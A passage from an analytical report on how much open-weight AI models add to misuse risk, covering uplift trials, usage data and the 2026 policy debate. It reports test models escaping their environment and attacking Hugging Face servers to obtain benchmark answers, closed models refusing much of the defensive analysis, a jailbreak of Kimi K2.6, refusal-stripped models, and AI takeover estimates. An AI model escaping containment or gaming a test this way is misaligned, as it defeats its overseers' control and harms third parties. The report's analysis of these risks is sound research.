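Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, so the hands-on step may have been less of a barrier than it first appeared. People who chose correctly may have been more careful, so the other 31 would probably not have done as well even with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift, but nobody has published one.

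### Written attack plans

Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, is larger than either but further from physical work. Working with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, the team asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group had only the internet. A second used an unnamed, not yet released Amazon model from the start. A third wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts scored all the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

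The team counted uplift as material only if some score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, and by a statistically significant amount, both for plans written with the model from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that test. Yet in all four fields, experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted plans as reflecting expert-level instruction. A model can therefore teach well without helping people write better plans than they would with a search engine.

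The revision comparison had no group that revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra day of work. Gupta and colleagues also describe balancing the groups by earlier experience with AI, which is weaker than random assignment if that is all they did. The strict rule could also miss moderate effects, because only 35 to 49 people in each field had the model from the start.

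After the trial, Amazon trained the model further to address the problem and updated its content moderation. In a retest, the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Neither protection would have remained effective if Amazon had published the weights.

### Hacking, with chatbots and then with agents

RAND ran the main randomised trial of hacking between September 2025 and January 2026, for the UK's AI Security Institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half of the 157 participants received AI tools, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks.

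Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI, and AI's effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Each half of the trial had fewer than 80 people, and even fewer novices, so chance could easily produce an 18-point gap. AI helped most at the start, where it seemed to give novices the basic skills or motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference wasn't significant either.

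The models in the trial kept their safeguards. Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. They would not have needed these extra attempts with an open model whose refusals had been removed, so the trial may understate how much such a model could help.

The trial's result was out of date within weeks of publication. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. In the trial, nearly everyone failed the harder challenges despite having eight hours and a chatbot.

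This was a test of agents and had no control group, so it gives no uplift figure. At least one agent also exploited progress that another model had already made on the same system, and the targets had no active defenders. Even so, the main obstacle left for a novice on these challenges was installing Claude Code. GLM-5.2, an open model, matched Opus 4.6 on the UK institute's short hacking tasks, so a novice with GLM-5.2 and a free scaffold might well do the same, though nobody has tested this.

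In interviews for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 practitioners discussed how hard it is to run trials while the models, and people's skill with them, keep changing. The RAND results are a clear example. A trial measures a model, its surrounding software and its users' habits at one moment, and a change in the software alone can overturn the result.

### What the participants did not have to do

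| Trial | Who ran it | Models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Active Site | Closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Safety classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues, on screen | Scale AI and SecureBio | Mainly closed models from the same three companies | On |
| Gupta and colleagues, written plans | Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Unnamed Amazon model before release | Before the later protections |
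| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | RAND for the UK AI Security Institute | Closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | On |

In all four trials, the organisers gave participants a model that already worked. In the laboratory trial, people opened it from a home page on a supplied laptop, after four hours of training in using AI. Nobody had to find a machine with enough memory, rent processors, fix a faulty serving engine, pay for tokens or remove a refusal. This setup is fairly realistic for someone who would use an open model through a host, but it leaves out most of the difficulty for someone who insists on running a large model privately.

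Trials can also underestimate what people would do with released weights. Participants had hours or weeks, while a determined person may have a year. Participants also couldn't fine-tune the models, and they used the software they were given.

Active Site's laboratory trial is the closest available substitute for a test of open weights, because its models ran without the usual filters. By April 2026, an open model had passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. If biology followed the same pattern, the trial's result roughly indicates how much the best open models could have helped novices that spring, but it probably underestimates how much the stronger ones released since could help.

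None of these trials compared an open model with the best closed one, which is the comparison needed to measure marginal uplift. Cost is not the main obstacle. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's organisers put its total cost at $1.9 million and wrote that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Detecting a difference of a few points would still take thousands of people. But where the closed model refuses to help and the open one doesn't, the difference might be tens of points, which a trial with a few dozen people in each group could detect.

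Timing is a harder problem because preparing and running the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. The organiser therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and quicker tests for each release, so that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. The organiser limits this proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes published weights.

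## What people have done with released weights

Organisers of uplift trials supply a working model and set the task. Records of ordinary use cover people who found their own hardware or host and chose their own work, but they have no control group. Someone who did well with an open-weight model might have done as well with a closed one, so a record of use is evidence of uplift only if it also shows what the person could have done without the released weights.

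### Downloads and modified copies

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Their total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, whether a person or a program makes it. Automatic software tests that fetch a fresh copy on every run inflate the figure, especially for small models. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people counts as one download.

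Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of these downloads. At 4 bits per parameter they take up less than 5 GB, so they would fit on a gaming laptop's GPU. But the share of use on such machines could be much lower, because automatic tests also download models and a host can serve a very large number of customers from a single download.

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that about half of the models on its site had fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the top 200 models had 49.6% of all downloads. Interest in a model lasted about six weeks on average.

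Modified copies, or derivatives, are stronger evidence of use because someone had to do some work to make them, but the totals vary with the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Its August count, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448. That month Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand use a stricter rule, leaving out files that merely repackage a model for local use and anything with five downloads or fewer. Their data still contain a spike in June 2024 that they attribute mostly to spam.

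AI agents now add to these totals. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's autumn report. Growth in derivatives is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago that more people are making them.

### Tokens through hosts

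OpenRouter is a service that lets developers use many hosted models through one account. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from about a third in late 2025 to more than half by mid-2026, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese article on a report by Mozilla. In June, the five most used models were all open-weight. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 18.4 trillion tokens, and the most used closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, came sixth with 9 trillion.

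People seem to download small models and pay hosts to run large ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the popular large models, has 284 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop.

OpenRouter's customers could have sent the same requests to a closed model by changing one setting, so their choice is fairly good evidence that open models gave them something extra, most likely a lower price. 凤凰网 reports results from DeepSWE, a software engineering test that runs every model in the same scaffold. GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. At those prices, $100 pays for about 25 attempts and 17 solved tasks with GLM-5.3, compared with seven attempts and five solved tasks with Fable. GLM-5.3 therefore gives no uplift per attempt, but it solves more than three times as many tasks for the same money.

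OpenRouter's data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anybody who runs a model at home. Its customers also probably care more about price than most AI users do. Token counts are higher for models that write at length and for agents that resend the same context at every step, so a model with twice the tokens may not have done twice the work.

Besides price, people may want an open model because a closed one can be withdrawn or may not work where they are. On June 12, 2026, according to @IT, a US export order required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Businesses that relied on Fable lost it without notice, which left them with a worse alternative to open models. Other users never had a closed alternative. Mozilla's *The State of Open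 Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the handset. They have no signal, so they could not use a closed model through an API. Mozilla gives no figures for how many farmers use the model or whether their harvests improved.

Some success stories are ambiguous. @IT reports that the payments company Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% by serving open models with vLLM, and now handles 50 million requests a day with a third of the GPUs. The reported drop in GPUs suggests that Stripe was already running models itself. If so, much of the saving came from better serving software rather than from replacing a closed model with an open one.

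### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of open weights helping someone in 2026 began with an attack by closed models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, undisclosed model on a benchmark of hacking ability, with the models' safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that the answers might be stored at Hugging Face, and attacked its servers to get them, without any person directing them to do so. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13.

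Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because analysing an attack means submitting real attack commands and code. The disclosure did not name the models. PromptArmor quotes a later Hugging Face statement that Claude Opus and Fable refused "a large part" of the work.

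The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that this was a compressed version made by Nvidia. The team used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of the usual days. No attacker data or credentials left its systems.

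Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it has an interest in this account. But OpenAI, which had good reason to prefer a different account, confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containment and reconstruction with open models when the two companies made contact.

How much GLM-5.2 added depends on the alternative:

| Alternative | Could Hugging Face have used it in time? | What GLM-5.2 added |
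|---|---|---|
| Claude with its normal safeguards | Only for part of the work | The refused analysis, and privacy |
| A closed model with relaxed safeguards | Not as far as the public accounts show | Immediate use, and privacy |
| Analysis by hand | Yes | Days of work, by the company's own estimate |
| An older open model | Yes | Unknown |

The second row could change for future incidents. The Record reports that OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations its models without the restrictive filters. A company that already has such access when an attack starts would gain much less from open weights, mainly the ability to keep stolen passwords and attack code on its own machines. The last row matters especially for GLM-5.2, which was only weeks old. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already available, and the disclosure does not compare the two. The case is therefore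 much better evidence of the benefit of having some capable open model than of the benefit of releasing GLM-5.2.

According to Hugging Face, its team closed the flaw and rebuilt the affected machines, while an open model sped up the analysis. This account does not support Help Net Security's stronger claim that effective defence would have been impossible without an open model.

Few victims have Hugging Face's staff and processors. In a comment under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller firm could manage with Qwen 3.6 27B, and another replied that four DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop computers, would run GLM-5.2. Four Sparks have enough memory, since the model needs about 377 GB at 4 bits and they have 512 GB. They would cost about $25,000 at the price in the earlier Kimi K3 proposal. The firm would have to buy and test them before the attack, as Hugging Face also recommends.

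### Image generators

The evidence of harm is much clearer for open-weight image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified versions of these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It cites 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, and a 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues.

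People who generate images with released models face almost none of the obstacles that slow down users of large language models. Kapoor and colleagues noted that image models run on ordinary home hardware and that people without skill can use copies others have adapted. Users also need no scaffold, private data or expert judgement, because the picture is the finished product and anyone can see whether it looks real. Someone planning a cyberattack, by contrast, still has most of the work to do after the model has answered.

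Offenders' alternatives were also worse, because closed image services had guardrails and photo editing took skill and time. The open models therefore gave offenders marginal uplift in the strict sense, meaning they could do more than they could with the other tools available.

"Most common tool" describes which software offenders use. It does not measure how many more images exist because developers released the weights, since some offenders would have used something else, or how much harm releasing one more image model would do now. Offenders keep the models they already have, so a new release adds harm only where it improves on them, for example by being more realistic or easier to use.

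### Open language models and crime

For language models, *Open Technical Problems* offers weaker evidence. It cites 2025 research that identified variants of open models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual name for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

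The 8,000 figure is evidence that many people make such copies. We can't tell from that number whether anyone used one to commit a crime, whether users ran the copies at home or through a host, or whether the copies served them better than a jailbroken closed model. If these copies resemble the rest of the site, about half have had fewer than 200 downloads. Some people use them for ordinary purposes, such as writing horror fiction or, as Hugging Face found, studying an attack.

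CBS News describes a test in which a researcher at Mindgard, a company that sells AI security services, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information. The researcher manipulated the model's instructions and did not need to change its weights, so the release of the weights made little difference to the method. The test shows that the safeguards are weak, but nobody misused the answers, and CBS News does not compare them with what a search engine would have found.

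Closed developers, by contrast, can catch people misusing their models because the conversations run on their systems. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. A company that hosts an open model could in principle publish similar findings. For a copy on a private computer, evidence would have to come from another source, such as a seized machine, a confession or traces in the malware. A state agency that runs a model on its own servers is even harder to observe. A tally of published cases would therefore make open models look safer than closed ones even if criminals used both equally.

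The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is for a victim to identify the model behind an attack. On July 16 the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and still could not tell whether a closed model or an unrestricted open one had produced them. OpenAI settled the question by tracing suspicious activity it noticed in its own systems on July 19. If the attacker had been running an open model privately, no developer could have done that.

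### Research

At the latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, 凤凰网 reports. Some of the open-weight studies would have been impossible without the weights, such as Yang and Armour's measurements of how rounding affects quality, or O'Brien and colleagues' attempts to put filtered-out knowledge back into a model. Others could have used a closed model but chose an open one because it was cheaper or because it would still be available in a year, which made the research easier to repeat.

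Scientists in other fields are also publishing more datasets and models. According to 凤凰网, they added 18,400 scientific datasets to Hugging Face between January 1 and November 20, 2026, up from 4,200 in the same period of 2025, and 14,800 scientific models, up from 6,200. Hugging Face's spring report mentions protein folding, molecular dynamics and drug discovery among the uses. General-purpose open models are much weaker at scientific work than OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on research tasks at a command line, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored below 10%.

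How much the release of the largest models has helped AI safety research depends partly on how much researchers use them. Some people in the field argued in 2025 that safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek V3 and R1, and had mostly worked on models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, including a small one trained on R1's output. R1 has 671 billion parameters. The full R1 did get some use, since *Open Technical Problems* credits its release with enabling independent safety research close to the frontier and cites two studies from 2025.

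By 2026 the claim no longer holds for testing, since CAISI ran the full GLM-5.2 and Irregular hosted its own copy of Kimi K3. It holds up better for work that changes a model, where O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used models of 6.9 billion parameters. The obvious reason is cost. A team can pay a host a few dollars for a model's answers, but to record what happens inside the model, it has to run the whole model on processors it controls. Services such as Tinker may lead to more safety research that trains the largest models, but they do not remove the cost of studying a model's internals.

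### Attempts that fail

Private use of released models hides benefits as well as harms. A therapist who runs a model locally to keep patients' words private leaves no more public trace than a fraudster does, and there is no good way to tell whether beneficial users outnumber harmful ones.

Case reports also leave out most failures. Hugging Face wrote about its investigation because it worked. A firm whose local model produced a wrong timeline would have less reason to publish, and might never find out. Criminals who gave up are mostly missing as well. The uplift formula uses the share of attempts that succeed with the model and the share that succeed without it. Case reports include some of the successes but almost none of the failures, so even a complete list of known cases would not give either share.

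Mozilla's survey with the research company SlashData is one of the few sources that count people who use models but have not run one in a live product. Among developers who add AI features to applications, 79% use open models and 71% use closed ones. Half use both, so many users of open models already have access to closed ones. Of the open-model users, 51% had run an open model in a live product, compared with 63% for closed models. That share rose with company size from 54% to 73% among users of closed models, but only from 53% to 57% among users of open ones.

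Mozilla concludes that the obstacle is tooling and trust, not the models' ability, since large companies could otherwise buy their way past it. This is only partly convincing. According to @IT, the gap between developers who had abandoned open models and those who stayed was largest for complaints about poor performance, at 12 percentage points, followed by integration with existing systems at 11 and maintenance at 10.

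The survey is not a trial either, and teams may choose open models for riskier or more experimental projects, which would fail more often with any model. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes one ambitious project of this kind, a medical model that researchers in Lausanne built with the Red Cross and tuned to its humanitarian guidelines. The researchers are preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania, which should measure the model's value better than download counts do.

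## How uplift estimates enter the decision to release

Developers cannot withdraw published weights, so they have to decide on a release before trials or records of use can show its effects. They rely on estimates of how much the model would add to what people can already do. In 2026 companies and officials argued over how much those estimates should count and who should make them.

### The dispute of July 2026

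The argument began when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output.

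On July 24 a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic never did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. The signatories have business interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies run their own models.

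The administration has since sided mostly with the signatories. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported in August that the government's voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open ones. Officials are also considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two Republican committee chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models at all. The exemption depends on whether a model's weights are public, and the proposed limits depend on its country of origin. None of these measures depends on how much a model helps anyone do harm.

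### Whether access helps defenders more than attackers

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates a few points of failure. In terms of the uplift formula, they assume that attackers already have good alternatives and that many defenders don't.

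Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in fits that assumption, because closed models carried out the attack and closed services then refused to do much of the analysis. But the case involved one skilled defender with its own processors, so it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the same weights.

Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and biology worries him most. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. He argues that defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed COVID-19 vaccines.

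If he is right, giving both sides the same model would not make them equal. A software company can send out a fix soon after a model finds a flaw, though customers may be slow to install it. But if a model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions.

Information is also only part of what an attacker needs. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found that open models were quite comparable to frontier models in ability and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. But she describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Her team therefore recommends obstacles along the whole path, including screening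 orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and being able to trace an attack to its source.

Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He opposes banning US companies from using Chinese open models because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate US businesses. Tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

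Such tests could measure what a model can do before and after someone removes its safeguards. They would be less useful for assessing the balance between attack and defence, which also depends on how fast people install patches or produce vaccines.

### Who can use a frontier model

Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.AI, argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.AI publishes large models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument holds well for actors who buy their own hardware, but it is weaker for those willing to rent a cluster for a single project.

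The framework does not treat this as a reason for leniency, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. The framework recommends that developers consider an open model dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and that they judge the open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning.

Tse and colleagues scale the precautions to how the open model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard evaluations, and one well below them needs only light measures. The weakness of this scale is that it is based on the best closed models, which aren't an alternative for people whose requests they refuse.

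The framework sorts releases into three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access through an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

A paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA from October takes the perspective of companies that deploy models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the paper's central claim: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". Risk also depends on what the model is for and what safeguards surround it. Providers of closed models usually supply filters and monitoring, while a company that downloads weights has to add its own and check that nobody has tampered with the file. This is sound advice for an honest company,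 but it has little bearing on misuse, because a criminal who downloads the same weights will not add safeguards.

### Decisions that rested on marginal uplift

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in July, explains that the company's two Inkling models were not at the frontier, so it mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no new uplift on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tests, and the company released the weights.

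It also asked whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, for instance because it accepts images and sound or is easy to customise. This is useful to ask because two models with equal scores can give unequal uplift if one is cheaper to run or easier to adapt.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss in 2025, although Wallace and colleagues also compared it with a closed model. The argument gets easier to make with every release by another developer, which is the problem of the moving baseline. Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier. It proposes to widen access in stages, from monitored use to hosted fine-tuning to published weights, and to move to the next stage only when the evidence supports it.

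NTIA faced the same shortage of evidence in 2024, when it advised the US government on whether to restrict model weights. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, and too little to rule them out later. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. It also argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to judge the risks.

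That plan depends on what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes one comment that estimates the runway at six months to a year and another that estimates it at about a year and a half. Recent measurements that include private tests or hacking tasks put it at roughly four to eight months. Within that time, a government would have to notice the ability, agree on a response and carry it out. NTIA said in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to do this for many risks.

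### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that releasing open models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is relative to a world where nobody releases such models and closed ones have good safeguards. The figure is an average over possible outcomes, so most years would see few deaths or none and a rare year would see millions.

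Most of the toll, he says, comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. He thinks release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Those two numbers do not produce his total:

0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

100,000 ÷ 30 million = 0.33% a year

Greenblatt does not show how he gets from the added chance of a pandemic to 100,000 deaths a year, but he mentions two things that could explain it. Pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the average. If the added chance were 0.15% a year, the average pandemic would have to kill 67 million people, as it would if nine in ten killed 30 million and one in ten killed 400 million. He also suggests that a widely reported attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. Either way, much of the 100,000 comes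 from kinds of events on which there is almost no data. He calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, reaches a lower figure using a different method. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10 in 100 science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and lets them plan a worrying attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

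| Estimate | Added chance per year | Deaths per event | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's stated inputs | 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Greenblatt's total, at 30 million deaths per event | 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 0.85% | 1.4 million (implied) | 12,000 |

The second estimate has a higher chance of an event but a far lower toll per event. It covers only lone attackers, and its scenario concerns AI in general, not open weights specifically.

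Both estimates assume the uplift and work out its consequences. In 2025 Greenblatt thought it quite plausible that models already on sale had crossed the thresholds in companies' safety policies, and he put the probability at perhaps 35% for a well-prompted o3. The Active Site laboratory trial, which used models of that generation, was too small to show whether they had.

Greenblatt's figure also omits the cost of running the model. That cost would probably stop few people who were otherwise capable of an attack, since renting a cluster for a few hours costs little compared with a laboratory. The risk of being exposed by using a hosting provider or rented cluster might stop more of them.

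Suppose one would-be attacker in ten accepts that exposure and the others wait nine months for an equally capable model that runs on a home computer. The expected toll would drop from 100,000 to about 32,500 in the first year, then return to 100,000. On these assumptions, the cost of running a large model mostly delays the harm.

If attackers can jailbreak closed models, open models add less risk than Greenblatt estimates, because the world without open releases is already more dangerous than he assumes. His figure also covers the whole category of such models. Once one is public, a second of similar ability adds much less risk, so a developer can't attribute the full 100,000 to each new release.

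He thinks some measures could cut the toll substantially. Filtering virology out of the training data might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three, and much stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of it for models at this level of ability. That screening would stop being enough once models could substantially help with research into new weapons.

### Why Greenblatt does not campaign against release

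Greenblatt would judge release harmful if he weighed only the lost lives against the ordinary economic benefits. He values those lives at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the benefits are that large. He reaches a different conclusion because he worries more about AI systems taking control from humans. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies study and retrain models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, counting takeover and other causes.

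A toll of 100,000 is about 0.0012% of the world's population. If a year of open releases lowered the expected 20% by 0.0012 percentage points, the releases would prevent about as many deaths as they caused. Anyone who shares his view of takeover would therefore need only a very small benefit to accept a toll this large.

The same calculation would count against release if open releases slightly raised the risk of takeover. Greenblatt concedes that they could, by helping outsiders advance AI capabilities, but he thinks the net effect is probably good. The benefit may also be smaller than he assumes, since research that alters models or looks inside them still mostly uses small ones. He notes that the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

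Greenblatt calls release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, so he does not campaign for it. He also thinks that people who worry mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against it, because they would get into a damaging fight with supporters of open models over releases that are probably good on balance. He would rather press companies to keep their safety commitments and report their tests honestly.

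He expects to change his mind once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Models may soon meet the first condition. Willison notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter on July 28 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If closed models reach that point, the measured lags between closed and open models suggest that open ones could follow within months.

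### Waiting for the first harm

The blogger Scott Alexander also declines to campaign against open weights, for political reasons more than moral ones. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he argues that the public resists preparing for a disaster but reacts strongly, often too strongly, once a small one happens. He concludes that campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for the first harm would leave it too late to act. He counts AI takeover as such a case because a clever system would hide its intentions until it could win.

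He argues that hacking is different. Criminals would use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would restrict the models long before the internet collapsed. He expects the same of bioterrorism, because most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median death toll in the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to lead to a ban.

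Alexander states the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack during the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts arrive at random, the chance of seeing none is

P(no attempt) = e^(−attempts per year × years)

With one attempt every two years and a year between the two stages, the chance of no warning would be 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If it made them four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would drop to 14%. His case therefore depends heavily on a guess about how many people would try. He adds that hacking alone should get the public's attention.

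People must also recognise the warning, which is hard if the attacker ran the model privately. A ban passed afterwards could stop later releases, at least in the countries that adopted it, but not the use of models already public. Waiting for a warning is much safer if the first harm comes while the public models are still weak.

### Uplift, values and power

Some supporters of open weights base their case mainly on freedom. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security.

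| Whose position | What they favour | Assumption about uplift | What else it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and its co-signatories | No early restrictions | Defenders need, and can use, what attackers already have | Competition, customer control, US leadership |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Mandatory tests, no ban | Attackers may gain more, above all in biology | Keeping authoritarian states behind the US |
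| Tse and colleagues | Precautions scaled to ability | Frontier misuse needs large resources | Spreading power beyond a few countries and companies |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA, in Help Net Security | Controls supplied by whoever deploys the model | Open and closed models share many of the same risks | The duties of honest companies |
| NTIA | Monitoring, with restriction held in reserve | Marginal risk unproven in 2024 | Strong evidence before restriction |
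| Greenblatt | No campaign either way | Large uplift for amateurs past a threshold | The weight he gives to AI takeover |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Waiting for early harms | Uplift grows gradually enough to give a warning | Users' independence, and saving political effort |
| Cato Institute | No restrictions on open models | Open models are not inherently more dangerous | Liberty and innovation |

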